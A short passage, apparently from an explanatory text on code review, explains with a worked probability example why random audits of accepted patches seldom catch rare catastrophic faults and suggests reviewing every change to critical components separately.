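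Random audits are also poor at finding rare, catastrophic faults. If one accepted patch in 1,000 contains such a fault, an audit of 100 patches has only about a 10% chance of including it. A team could therefore use the random sample to measure how well its ordinary reviews work, and separately examine every change to the parts of the system where a single fault would be intolerable.
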